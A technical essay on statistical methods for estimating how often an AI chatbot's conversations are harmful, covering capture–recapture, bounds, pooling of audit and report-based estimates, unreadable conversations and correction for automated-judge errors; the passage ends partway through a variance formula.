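If users report 10% of harmful conversations and reviewers have confirmed 1,000 reports, there should be 1,000/0.10 = 10,000 harmful conversations. Ecologists count animals in the same way. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. This is called capture–recapture, and its simplest formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator:

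harmful conversations = (confirmed reports × harmful conversations in the audit) / (harmful conversations in both).

Here it gives 1,000 × 100/10 = 10,000.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applies the method to two disease databases, lists the usual assumptions. The population must be clearly defined, the records must link reliably, the two sources must not rely on each other, and every case must have the same chance of entering each source. User reports violate the last assumption, and combining them with another unrepresentative source can produce a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of the 10,000 harmful conversations are obvious and half are subtle. Users report 18% of the obvious ones and 2% of the subtle ones, while an automated filter flags 90% and 10%. The reports then contain 1,000 harmful conversations, the filter's list contains 5,000,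 and 820 are in both. The formula gives about 6,100 harmful conversations instead of 10,000, because both sources mostly catch the obvious ones.

A random audit solves this problem because every harmful conversation has the same chance of being drawn, whether or not a user reported it. The reporting rate among harmful conversations in the audit is therefore a fair estimate of the rate in the whole log. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call such a sample an "anchor stream" and make no assumptions about how cases enter the other source. The draw must not affect who reports, so *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary testing has closed.

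Even when the capture–recapture estimate is valid, it is imprecise. It relies on a reporting rate estimated from about 10 conversations, so both that rate and the estimated harm rate have a relative error of about 30%, compared with 10% for the audit alone. If only 5 of the audit's 100 harmful conversations had been reported, capture–recapture would give a harm rate of 2%, while the audit alone would still give 1%.

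Doerfler and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations of a population of 10,000 with 500 infected people. About 38% of the infected were in the voluntary testing data, and the random sample had 1,000 people. A version of Lincoln–Petersen that reduces bias in small samples had a standard deviation of 89 cases, compared with 65 for the random sample alone. Their preferred estimator had a standard deviation of 52. It works like Kim and Tam's estimator, except that it treats volunteers who tested negative as if they had never volunteered. A company that kept only its confirmed reports could therefore still use it:

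1,000 + 999,000 × 90/9,990 = 10,000.

They also applied the three methods to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 confirmed recurrences, and a random sample of 200 patients contained 31, including 12 that the hospital reports had also identified. All three estimates of the total were about 160. The 95% interval was 120 to 263 for capture–recapture, 113 to 206 for the random sample alone, and 130 to 204 for the preferred estimator.

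Capture–recapture is most useful to someone who doesn't know how large the audit was. Suppose a company tells a regulator only that a random audit found 100 harmful conversations, 10 of which users had reported, and that it has confirmed 1,000 reports in all. The regulator can estimate that there were 10,000 harmful conversations without knowing how many conversations the company sampled or how many took place in total.

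### Carrying an old reporting rate forward

Companies receive reports every day but may audit only occasionally. Between audits, an operator could divide each month's confirmed reports by the reporting rate from the last audit. If the true reporting rate stays constant, the operator can estimate month-to-month percentage changes quite precisely, because any error in the audited rate changes every month's estimate by the same factor. A rise from 1,000 to 1,300 confirmed reports would mean about 30% more harm, whether the true reporting rate was 8% or 12%.

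Dividing confirmed reports by a past reporting rate gives the wrong number of harmful conversations if the rate has since changed. Suppose news coverage of chatbot harms prompts users to report 20% of harmful conversations instead of 10%. Reviewers now confirm 2,000 reports instead of 1,000, and dividing by the old rate gives 20,000 harmful conversations. The estimated harm rate doubles to 2%, although the amount of harm is unchanged.

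The operator may be able to detect this from reports of harmless conversations. If the news coverage also doubles those, from 990 to 1,980, the operator can see that users report 0.2% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%. Assuming that harmful conversations are still 100 times as likely to be reported gives them a reporting rate of 20%, and the correct harm rate of 1%. But that ratio can change too. If the coverage describes one particular harm and only reports of that harm increase, this method still gives a harm rate of 2%. If a better model makes fewer ordinary mistakes and this halves the harmless reports, the method gives 2%, when the old reporting rate would have given the correct 1%.

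Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, carried forward a similar ratio for COVID-19 tests in England. Most tests went to people with symptoms or a higher risk of infection, so the share of positive tests greatly overstated how common the virus was. A separate study, REACT, tested random samples of the population in rounds. Nicholson and colleagues used its results to estimate how much higher the odds of being tested were for infected people than for uninfected people in each of nine regions. They assumed that this odds ratio changed smoothly over time and used it to correct the test results of smaller areas.

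To test this without a current random sample, they left out the January 2021 REACT round and estimated that month's local infection rates. The average error was only 0.05 percentage points, though the estimates were less precise. This is encouraging, but they had random samples from both before and after the gap, while an operator estimating this month's harm rate has only earlier audits.

The uncertainty should therefore grow with time since the last audit. If the reporting rate typically drifts by 20% a month in a random direction, after six months it could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.6 times its old value. A harm rate estimate based on the old value would be uncertain by the same factors, even if the last audit had measured the reporting rate perfectly.

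### Bounds without a labelled audit

If there has never been a labelled audit, the operator knows only that 1,000 of the reported conversations were harmful and 990 were harmless. Nobody has reviewed the other 998,010 conversations, so the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all of them were harmless, to 99.9%, if all were harmful. These worst-case bounds need no assumption about reporting. Without such an assumption, the operator can narrow them much only by labelling a random audit sample.

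*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) starts from similar bounds on COVID-19 prevalence and adds the assumption that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as uninfected people. Assuming likewise that harm doesn't make a report less likely would lower the upper bound from 99.9% to 50.3%, which is the harmful share of the reports. For harms that users enjoy or don't recognise, the reverse may be true, which would make the harmful share of the reports a lower bound.

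Even wide bounds can settle some questions. By mid-April 2020, Stoye's bounds showed that the infection fatality rate in Italy was well above that of flu, which some people had doubted. Similarly, a company that claims a harm rate below 0.05% must be wrong if reviewers have correctly confirmed harm in 0.1% of its conversations.

To get narrower bounds, the analyst has to limit how much more likely users are to report harmful conversations. Call this ratio k. The reports contain 1,000 harmful conversations for every 990 harmless ones, so

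θ/(1 − θ) = (1,000/990)/k.

Stoye uses a ratio of odds instead of a ratio of rates, but the two are almost the same when users report only a small share of both harmful and harmless conversations. For each value of k, the table shows the implied harm rate and the share of harmful conversations that users would have to be reporting.

| Reporting rate for harmful conversations, relative to harmless ones | Implied harm rate | Implied share of harmful conversations reported |
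|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.9% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 50.3% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 1,009 | 0.1% | 100% |

Every row fits the reports equally well. The last column may help an analyst rule out some rows, since users are unlikely to report every harmful conversation. But choosing between 5% and 20% requires evidence from outside the reports, and the harm rate differs by a factor of four between them.

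Other known facts can narrow the range, but only if they are related to harm. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* suggests discarding assumptions about selection that conflict with known response rates or population averages. For example, if the analyst allows different ratios for different topics, the weights must still reproduce the number of conversations about each topic in the log.

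The analyst would learn more from a small labelled audit. If reviewers labelled 500 randomly drawn conversations and found 5 harmful ones, the exact confidence interval for the harm rate would run from 0.3% to 2.3%. To get the same range from the reports, the analyst would have to know that k was between about 43 and 310.

### A selection-bias index from 0 to 1

The proxy pattern-mixture model replaces the ratio with a parameter, φ, that runs from 0 to 1. The analyst first trains a model on the labelled reports to predict harm from recorded features, then uses it to give every conversation a score, called a proxy for harm. The analyst then uses the gap between the average scores of reported and unreported conversations to estimate how much their harm rates differ.

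For a yes-or-no label, the method assumes that each conversation has an unobserved, normally distributed severity and is harmful if its severity is above zero. If φ is 0, reporting depends on the score but not on severity, so it is ignorable. If φ is 1, it depends on severity but not on the score. The average severity of unreported conversations differs from that of reported ones by

d × [φ + (1 − φ)ρ] / [φρ + (1 − φ)],

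where ρ is the correlation between score and severity among the reports, and d is the gap between the average scores, measured in standard deviations of the reports' scores. The multiplier of d is ρ when φ is 0, 1 when φ is 0.5 and 1/ρ when φ is 1.

Suppose that ρ is 0.5 in the running example, unreported conversations score one standard deviation lower on average than reported ones, and scores vary equally in both groups. The estimated harm rate is then 31% if φ is 0, 16% if φ is 0.5 and 2.4% if φ is 1. With a weaker proxy, where ρ is 0.2, the range widens to 0.1% to 42%.

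Andridge (2023) applied this method to the Facebook and Census Bureau surveys that had overestimated vaccination (*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*). With proxies built from demographic data, it would have revealed the direction of the error and given useful bounds on its size. The method is also practical for outsiders because, for the people who were not selected, it needs only summary statistics, such as the means and variances of their features (West, Little and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples*). A company could share these without releasing any conversations.

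The data contain no information about φ. Andridge treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and earlier work recommends 0.5 when a single estimate is needed. To make the choice easier to judge, Yiadom and Andridge (2024), in *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model*, work out how strongly the outcome would have to affect response for a given φ. In a US survey where 17.7% of respondents had no score for anxiety and depression, a φ of 1 would mean that about 75% of people with the worst possible score were missing, which they consider extreme. They conclude that values above 0.5 are often unrealistic.

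That advice may not apply to harm reports, because harm probably affects reporting more strongly than poor mental health affects whether people skip a survey question. In the example above, the true harm rate is 1%, but even the most extreme value of φ gives 2.4%, so the range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate. If reported and unreported conversations have the same distribution of scores, the method also finds no bias for any value of φ, however strongly harm affects reporting.

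### Variables that change harm but not reporting

Some methods try to estimate the effect of harm on reporting from data in which only the reports have labels. One approach needs an instrument, which is a variable that affects how often harm occurs but not how likely users are to report it when it occurs.

Suppose a company randomly assigns half of its million conversations to model A and half to model B. Model A causes 8,000 harmful conversations and model B causes 2,000, but the company doesn't know this. Users report 10% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, whichever model they use. Reviewers therefore find 800 harmful and 492 harmless reports for A, and 200 harmful and 498 harmless reports for B. If each harmful report stands for a conversations and each harmless report stands for b, then

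800a + 492b = 500,000

200a + 498b = 500,000.

The solution is a = 10 and b = 1,000, which gives the correct total of 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 harmful conversations. The company has found both reporting rates without reviewing any unreported conversations.

The estimated harm rate is very sensitive to chance. If model B had received 510 harmless reports instead of 498, the estimate would be 2.9%. If it had received 486, the estimate would be negative. Such a count typically varies by about 22 by chance, so either result would be unremarkable. Because harm is rare, harmless conversations make up nearly all of both totals, and a small error in counting them can exceed the number of harmful ones.

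The assumption is also doubtful. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, but model B may cause subtler harms that users are less likely to notice. The reporting rate for harmful conversations would then differ between the models, and the equations would be wrong.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples*, developed a more general version for volunteer samples combined with an unlabelled random sample. They extend the pseudo-likelihood of Chen and colleagues by letting the chance of volunteering depend on the outcome as well as the features. In terms of harm reports, the method has three steps:

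1. Fit a model that predicts harm among the reported conversations.
2. Fit a logistic model of reporting that includes an effect of harm, choosing its coefficients so that the predicted pattern of reporting across features matches the reports and the audit.
3. Use both models to work out the chance of harm for every kind of conversation, reported or not, and average it over the audit.

An instrument among the features is enough to identify the effect of harm on reporting. Without one, identification depends on the exact mathematical form of the two models. The analyst can check the harm model against the labelled reports, but cannot check whether the instrument affects reporting or whether harm affects reporting in the way the logistic model assumes. The estimator also loses double robustness, because it uses the reporting model to calculate the prediction for all conversations, so a mistake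 in that model affects both parts of the estimator.

In simulations with a population of 20,000, the method removed most of the bias. When people with the outcome had about 2.2 times the odds of volunteering, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was 32% to 35% too high, while the new estimates were off by about 1% or less on average. Individual estimates were still noisy. With 500 volunteers and a random sample of 1,000, the typical error of the most precise version was 29% of the true value, compared with 38% for the biased doubly robust estimate. With these sample sizes, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 92% of the time.

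These conditions favoured the method because the simulated data followed the assumed models exactly, about a third of the population had the outcome, and the outcome's effect on volunteering was far weaker than the hundredfold effect in the running example.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a Spanish survey from January 2021, using 584 volunteers recruited through online advertisements and a random phone sample of 881 people. They assumed that self-rated health affects a person's mood but does not directly affect whether they take part. Of the volunteers, 43.9% reported a good mood. Methods that assume ignorable participation gave population estimates of 40% to 42%, while the new method gave 30% to 31%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The estimated effect of mood on participation was not statistically significant (p = 0.46), and the data are compatible with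 either a large effect or none. Liu and colleagues kept the effect in the model because psychological research suggests that people in a good mood are more willing to take part.

### Variables that change reporting but not harm

An operator can easily create a variable that affects reporting but not harm by showing a more prominent report button to randomly chosen users. Random assignment ensures that the harm rate is the same in both groups, apart from chance, provided the button doesn't change the conversations.

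Suppose half of the million conversations have the new button, which doubles both reporting rates. Reviewers confirm harm in 1,000 reported conversations out of those 500,000, so the harm rate is at least 0.2%. They find no harm in another 990, so the rate is at most 99.8%. The experiment has narrowed the worst-case bounds by only 0.2 percentage points.

Economists often use the Heckman selection model to get a single estimate from this kind of variable. It assumes that unobserved influences on reporting and on harm follow a joint normal distribution, and estimates the correlation between them. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* describes the usual version, in which some variables predict response but not the outcome. Under the model, if the correlation is positive, the harmful share of reports falls as more people report. In the button experiment, the share is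 50.3% in both groups. The model would therefore fit the data perfectly with a correlation of zero and estimate a harm rate of 50.3%. The data could not be used to detect the error, because it comes from the assumed shape of the relationship between reporting and harm.

Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023), in *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes*, do not assume a normal distribution and settle for a range instead of a single estimate. In one of their examples, a variable that affected only whether outcomes were missing narrowed the range considerably. In the groups where that variable made outcomes easiest to observe, only 12% to 16% were missing. In another example, between 28% and 49% were missing in every group, and the variable hardly narrowed the range until they also assumed a direction for the bias. With user reports, more than 99% of the labels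 are missing, far more than in either example.

Suppose the company asks a random group of users for permission to review their conversations, 80% agree, and reviewers find that 1% of those conversations are harmful. The harm rate for the whole group is then between 0.8% and 20.8%. If harm is no more common among people who refuse, the rate is between 0.8% and 1%. If people are more likely to refuse after a harmful conversation, the rate is between 1% and 20.8%.

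## Pooling the audit estimate with a report-based estimate

A regulator, or a company that strips identifiers from its reports, may hold two estimates of the same harm rate, one from a labelled audit and one from user reports, that it cannot link. It can still take a weighted average. Write θ̂ₐ for the audit estimate and θ̂ᵣ for the report-based one, which would normally be the doubly robust estimate. The pooled estimate is

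θ̂ = (1 − w) θ̂ₐ + w θ̂ᵣ,

where w is the weight on the reports. If the two estimates have variances Vₐ and Vᵣ and covariance C, the pooled variance is

(1 − w)² Vₐ + w² Vᵣ + 2w(1 − w) C,

which is smallest when

w = (Vₐ − C) / (Vₐ + Vᵣ − 2C).

*Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) gives this weight and shows how to estimate C. According to Čiginas and colleagues, a common, simpler choice is to weight each source by its sample size, which rarely minimises the variance. With 10,000 audited conversations and 1,990 reports, that rule would put 17% of the weight on the reports, however precise they were.

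### Why the two estimates are correlated

The doubly robust estimate uses the features of the audited conversations to represent the whole log. Suppose health conversations are harmful more often than others, and the audit happens to include too many of them. Then the audit's harm rate and the average prediction over the audited conversations will both tend to be too high.

For a simple random audit and a correct outcome model, the covariance C is the variance of the predictions divided by the number of audited conversations. In the earlier health example, the standard errors were 0.10 percentage points for the audit estimate and 0.17 for the report-based estimate. Topic explains only 2% of the variance in harm labels, so the correlation between the two estimates is about 0.01. Pooling them gives a standard error of 0.086 points, whether or not the analyst accounts for C.

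Better features increase C, the covariance between the two estimates. Suppose the standard errors are 0.10 points for the audit estimate and 0.05 points for the report-based estimate, and half of the report-based estimate's variance comes from the audited features. An analyst who assumed independence would report a pooled standard error of 0.045 points, but the actual standard error would be 0.049 points.

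Rueda and colleagues (2023) claimed that the two estimates are independent if the report-based one uses only a reporting model. Seaman and colleagues prove that this is wrong, because the audited features also help fit the reporting model. An operator with features for the whole log can avoid the problem by using those instead of the audited features. A regulator with only the two published figures cannot calculate C and would have to ask the company for it.

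### What a small hidden bias does

The formula for w assumes that both estimates are unbiased. If the standard errors are again 0.10 and 0.05 but the estimates are now independent, the weight on the reports is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. The pooled standard error is then 0.045 points, the same as an audit with five times as many labels would give.

Now suppose the report-based estimate is 0.15 points too high. At a true harm rate of 1%, this would happen if users were only about 15% more likely to report a harmful conversation than a harmless one with the same features. The pooled estimate is then 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 points too high. Its 95% interval is ±0.088 points, so it contains the true rate only about 23% of the time. The pooled estimate's root-mean-square error is 0.128 points, compared with 0.10 for the audit alone.

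Collecting more reports makes this worse. If the report-based standard error fell to 0.01 points and the bias stayed the same, the weight on the reports would rise to 0.99 and the interval would almost never contain the true rate.

With independent estimates, pooling reduces the mean squared error only if

bias² < Vₐ + Vᵣ.

In other words, the bias has to be smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, which is 0.112 points here. For the pooled interval to keep at least 90% coverage, the bias would have to be much smaller, below about 0.036 points.

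### Testing before pooling

An obvious safeguard is to pool only when the two estimates agree. Gao and Yang (2023), in *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples*, develop this idea into what they call a test-and-pool estimator. For a single harm rate, the test in effect compares

T = (θ̂ᵣ − θ̂ₐ)² / (Vₐ + Vᵣ − 2C)

with a cutoff, which is 3.84 for a test at the 5% level. If T is below the cutoff, the analyst pools. Otherwise the analyst uses the audit alone.

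In the example, the expected difference is 0.15 points and its standard error is 0.112, so the test detects the bias only about 27% of the time. Testing first leaves the root-mean-square error at 0.128 points, the same as for pooling without a test, because the test tends to reject when chance has made the audit estimate too low. The analyst then falls back on an audit estimate that is, on average, 0.11 points too low. If the analyst reports the usual interval for whichever estimate the test selects, that interval contains the true rate only about 41% of the time.

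Large biases are much less dangerous, because the test almost always detects them. In the running example, the reports give a harm rate of 50% and the audit gives 1%, so the bias is obvious without a formal test. Gao and Yang therefore focus on biases about as large as the sampling error. They prove that, in this range, the distribution of the test-and-pool estimate depends on the size of the bias, which the data cannot determine precisely. They choose the cutoff and the pooling weight together to minimise the estimated mean squared error, instead of fixing the cutoff at 5%.

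They tested the method on 2,000 simulated datasets, each with about 600 people in the random sample and 5,000 volunteers. An unrecorded variable affected the outcome and, in two of the three scenarios, also affected who volunteered. The table shows squared error as a percentage of the random sample's, and the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Hidden selection | Squared error, always pooled | Squared error, test-and-pool | Coverage, always pooled | Coverage, test-and-pool |
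|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 73% | 96% | 92% |
| Slight | 78% | 90% | 85% | 93% |
| Strong | 7,000% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

When selection was slight, always pooling still had the smallest squared error, but its intervals were already too narrow. Using the test protected against strong selection but lost much of the possible gain.

### Intervals after a test

The test-and-pool intervals in the table include an adjustment for the test. Gao and Yang compare T with a second cutoff. If T is above it, the bias is so clear that the test would almost certainly reject again in a new sample, and an ordinary interval is valid. If T is below it, they calculate how far the estimate could plausibly be from the truth under every possible bias, and use the widest limits. They prove that this interval covers the truth at least 95% of the time in large samples.

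In their simulations, little of the gain in precision remained after the adjustment. When they set the second cutoff by a fixed formula, coverage was 95% to 96%, but the intervals were at most about 1% narrower than those from the random sample alone. Choosing the cutoff from the data made the intervals up to 10% narrower, but coverage fell to 92% when there was no hidden selection. They acknowledge that the method may improve the estimate considerably but hardly narrow the interval.

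A better adjustment would not solve this. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, explain that any interval valid for every possible bias must be, on average, nearly as long as the unbiased estimate's own interval, even when the bias is zero. In their example, a study of how newspapers affected voter turnout, the coverage of the unadjusted interval chosen by a 5% test could fall to 67%.

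An operator that wants a shorter valid interval therefore needs information about the bias from somewhere other than the two estimates.

### Shrinking towards the audit

The operator can still try to reduce the typical error. If the bias had a known size b, the best weight on an independent report-based estimate would be

w = Vₐ / (Vₐ + Vᵣ + b²),

so the squared bias counts as extra variance. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, prove that pooling with this weight always reduces the mean squared error, however large the bias. With a bias of 0.15 points, the weight on the reports falls from 0.8 to 0.29 and the root-mean-square error is 0.085 points.

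The guarantee no longer holds when b is unknown. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) replaces b² with the observed squared difference between the two estimates. The further apart the estimates are, the more weight the audit gets.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend a method called soft thresholding, which limits how far the reports can move the estimate. If the estimates differ by less than λ standard errors of their difference, the analyst pools fully. Otherwise the analyst stops at the shift that a difference of λ standard errors would have caused. A good approximation to the best λ is

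λ = 0.45 − 0.24 ln(pooled variance / audit variance).

In the example, the variance ratio is 0.2, so λ is 0.84 and the reports can change the audit estimate by at most 0.075 points.

The next table gives each method's root-mean-square error in percentage points, assuming independent, normally distributed estimates with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.05.

| Method | No bias | Bias of 0.15 | Worst possible bias |
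|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Always pool | 0.045 | 0.128 | No limit |
| Pool unless a 5% test rejects | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.147 |
| Shrink by the observed difference | 0.076 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| Soft thresholding | 0.061 | 0.099 | 0.125 |

Shrinking and soft thresholding are both better than the 5% test. With a bias of 0.15 points, they do about as well as the audit alone, and their worst cases are milder. But Oberst and colleagues point out that no method can beat the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. The worst cases occur when the bias is large enough to make the estimate noticeably worse but too small to detect reliably.

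A company that publishes many harm rates at once can get a stronger guarantee. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) gives conditions under which shrinking several estimates together has a lower total error than using the unbiased data alone. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for a particular harm, such as encouraging self-harm, could still get worse.

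### Widening the interval by an assumed maximum bias

If the operator assumes the bias is no larger than some number B, the interval can be shorter. Armstrong and colleagues make the interval just wide enough to have at least 95% coverage for any bias up to B.

Suppose B is 0.15 points. Keeping the weight of 0.8 on the reports and widening the interval gives ±0.194 points, almost the same as the audit's ±0.196. Reducing the weight to 0.29 gives ±0.164, which the audit alone would need about 4,200 more labels to match. But if the true bias were 0.30 points, twice B, the coverage of this narrower interval would fall to 86%.

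### Keeping the audit as the headline

The operator can also publish the audit estimate unchanged and use the reports to decide where to look next. This doesn't require matching individual reports to the log, as long as both record something like the topic.

In the health example, 4% of health reports and 0.25% of other reports are harmful. Based on those rates, about half of next month's 10,000 audit labels would go to health conversations, which make up a fifth of the log. If the harm rates stay the same, this reduces the audit's standard error from 0.10 to 0.079 points and its interval to ±0.155 points. This interval is shorter than the one that assumed a maximum bias of 0.15 points, and it requires no assumption about why users report. If harm affects reporting and the rates are misleading, this affects only the audit's precision.

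A sudden gap between the two estimates, which averaging would hide, is also worth investigating. It could mean that users have changed how they report or have noticed a harm missing from the auditor's definition.

### When pooling is defensible

Pooling is defensible if earlier evidence puts an upper limit on the bias that is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and if the operator fixes the weight in advance and widens the interval by that limit. Agreement between this month's estimates is not enough. Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter test that allows pooling only when the data show that the bias is small. In the example, the difference has a standard error of 0.112 points, so under the usual form of such a test no single month's result could show that the bias is below 0.112 points.

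Past audits can supply the evidence, but slowly. Averaging the difference between the two estimates over 24 months would give a standard error of 0.023 points and a margin of error of 0.045. If the bias had stayed constant for those two years, this could show that pooling is likely to reduce the typical error, but not that the bias is below the 0.036 points needed for an unwidened interval to have 90% coverage. A single audit of 250,000 conversations would have a standard error of 0.02 points and could test the report-based method faster, but the operator would have to repeat it whenever the model, the users or the report button changed substantially. An operator without this evidence should publish the audit estimate alone.

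## Unreadable conversations and wrong labels in the audit

The audit estimate is unbiased only if reviewers correctly label every conversation the auditor draws. Reviewers can't read some conversations because users have deleted them, privacy settings block access, or a business contract bars the operator from keeping any text. Reviewers and automated judges also mislabel some of the conversations they can read.

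### Drawn conversations that nobody can read

Suppose reviewers cannot read 200,000 of the million conversations in the running example. Of these, 3% are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the other 800,000. That makes 6,000 + 4,000 = 10,000 harmful conversations, so the true harm rate is still 1%.

An audit of 10,000 will include about 8,000 readable conversations, 40 of them harmful. If the auditor drops the unreadable ones, the estimate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.35% to 0.65%. Neither a larger audit nor replacing each unreadable conversation with another random draw would correct this. The average error is

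share unreadable × (readable harm rate − unreadable harm rate) = 0.2 × (0.5% − 3%) = −0.5 points.

The auditor controls which conversations enter the audit but not which of them are readable. A conversation's chance of getting a label is therefore πᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is its unknown chance of being readable. User reports have the same problem, but more than 99% of their labels are missing, compared with only a fifth in the audit. Without any assumption about the unreadable conversations, and ignoring sampling error, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20.4%.

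The best remedy is to lose fewer conversations. An operator could label each one as soon as the auditor draws it, before the user has time to delete it. If that cut the unreadable share to 5% and the gap between the two harm rates stayed at 2.5 points, the error would shrink to about 0.13 points.

### Estimating the chance of being readable

Survey statisticians call the problem item nonresponse, which means that someone takes part in a survey but leaves a question blank. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys*, adapt the doubly robust estimator to it. Let Aᵢ be 1 if reviewers can read conversation i and 0 otherwise. Then

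θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [m̂ᵢ + Aᵢ(yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)/p̂ᵢ] / πᵢ, summing over all the drawn conversations.

Every conversation, readable or not, contributes its predicted chance of harm. A readable one also contributes its prediction error, scaled up to represent similar conversations that nobody could read. Predicting harm for unreadable conversations requires their features, so the operator should record topic, length and any risk score before the text disappears.

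Suppose all the harm occurs in conversations about personal problems. The audit draws 2,500 of these, but reviewers can read only 1,000 because users have deleted the rest. Of those 1,000, 40 are harmful. Reviewers can read 7,000 of the other 7,500 conversations in the audit. Each readable personal conversation then counts as 2.5, so the 40 harmful ones count as 100 of the 10,000 drawn, which gives the correct estimate of 1%. The standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, the same as for a fully readable audit of about 4,100 conversations.

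This works because the example assumes that readability is unrelated to harm among conversations with the same features. If people delete their most upsetting personal conversations first, the estimate will still be too low, and no one can detect this from the labels on the readable conversations. User reports can also link readability to harm. If the company keeps a copy of every reported conversation, a deleted one stays readable only if the user reported it, and users are more likely to report harmful conversations. Including the report indicator among the features accounts for this particular link.

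As with user reports, the estimate needs only one of the two models to be correct. But with flexible learners, the confidence intervals are valid only if both models converge to the truth and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. In their review of machine learning in surveys, Dagdoug and Haziza note that analysts rarely know how fast their models converge. They suggest combining several learners, which improves the chance that at least one is good enough.

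Their 2026 simulations tested this with samples of 500 to 4,000, ten features and about half the outcomes missing. The table covers the scenario where both the outcome and the chance of a response depended nonlinearly on the features. "Combined" is a weighted average of four learners. The last two columns show the squared error as a percentage of the squared error of an estimate that uses the true outcome and response functions.

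| Learners | Sample | Coverage without cross-fitting | Coverage with it | Squared error without | Squared error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 500 | 75.1% | 97.4% | 133% | 920% |
| XGBoost | 4,000 | 89.1% | 96.2% | 112% | 127% |
| Combined | 500 | 92.3% | 95.4% | 108% | 119% |
| Combined | 4,000 | 93.8% | 94.6% | 101% | 102% |

Cross-fitting corrected the intervals' coverage, as it had in Dagdoug and Haziza's earlier simulations, where it raised coverage from 82.6% to 95.1% in a sample of 200. But with XGBoost and a sample of 500, it also made the squared error about seven times larger, mostly because of the response model. When the outcome was linear, the squared error was 536% if only the response model used XGBoost and 122% if only the outcome model did. Dividing by a badly estimated probability can give a few conversations very large weights, so an operator with a small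 audit should prefer a simple readability model or a combination of learners.

Both sets of simulations have the same limits as Seaman's. They used continuous outcomes, and they did not test what happens when people delete conversations because they were harmful.

Dagdoug and Haziza also show how to share the result as an ordinary data file. The analyst keeps the labels of readable conversations and adds the same amount to the prediction for every unreadable one. This amount is chosen so that the weighted average equals the doubly robust estimate. If the outcome model ignores topic and predicts 0.5% for everything, the adjustment raises the prediction for each unreadable conversation to 3%. A regulator could then reproduce the overall rate of 1%, but would get 3.4% for personal conversations instead of the correct 4%. To prevent that error, the analyst can make a separate adjustment for each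 topic.

### Conversations missing from the list

Positivity fails in a way no model can correct if a contract bars the operator from keeping any of a customer's conversations, or if some conversations were never on the list the auditor drew from.

The operator may still know how many there were, for example from billing records. If they make up a share g of all conversations and the harm rate on the list is θₗ, the overall harm rate is between

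(1 − g)θₗ and (1 − g)θₗ + g.

If 5% of conversations are missing and the harm rate among the rest is 1%, the bounds on the overall harm rate are 0.95% and 5.95%. Sampling error widens them further. If the audit's interval for the 1% rate is 0.8% to 1.2%, the combined range is 0.76% to 6.14%.

Missing conversations barely change the lower bound, but each percentage point of them raises the upper bound by nearly a percentage point. The increase matters most for rare harms. If the listed rate is 1 in 100,000 and 0.1% of conversations are missing, the upper bound is about a hundred times the listed rate.

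Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption about the missing conversations. If they are at most five times as likely to be harmful as the listed ones, the upper bound in the first example falls from 5.95% to 1.2%. User reports can raise the lower bound, because each confirmed report of a harmful conversation outside the list adds one known case. An operator that doesn't know g should publish the rate only for the conversations on its list.

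### What a judge's mistakes do to the estimate

Suppose now that every conversation is readable but an automated judge labels them. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless ones that it clears. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% sounds good, but when the true harm rate is 1% it reports

0.90 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.89%.

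More than half of the conversations the judge flags are harmless. Its figure also understates changes in the harm rate. If the true rate halved, the figure would fall by less than a quarter, to 1.45%.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Writing p̂ for the share of conversations that the judge flags,

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

This gives 0.0089/0.89 = 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula for language-model judges, with q₁ and q₀ estimated from conversations that people have also labelled. If m₁ of these are harmful and m₀ are harmless, and the judge labels n conversations in all, the variance is about

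[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)².

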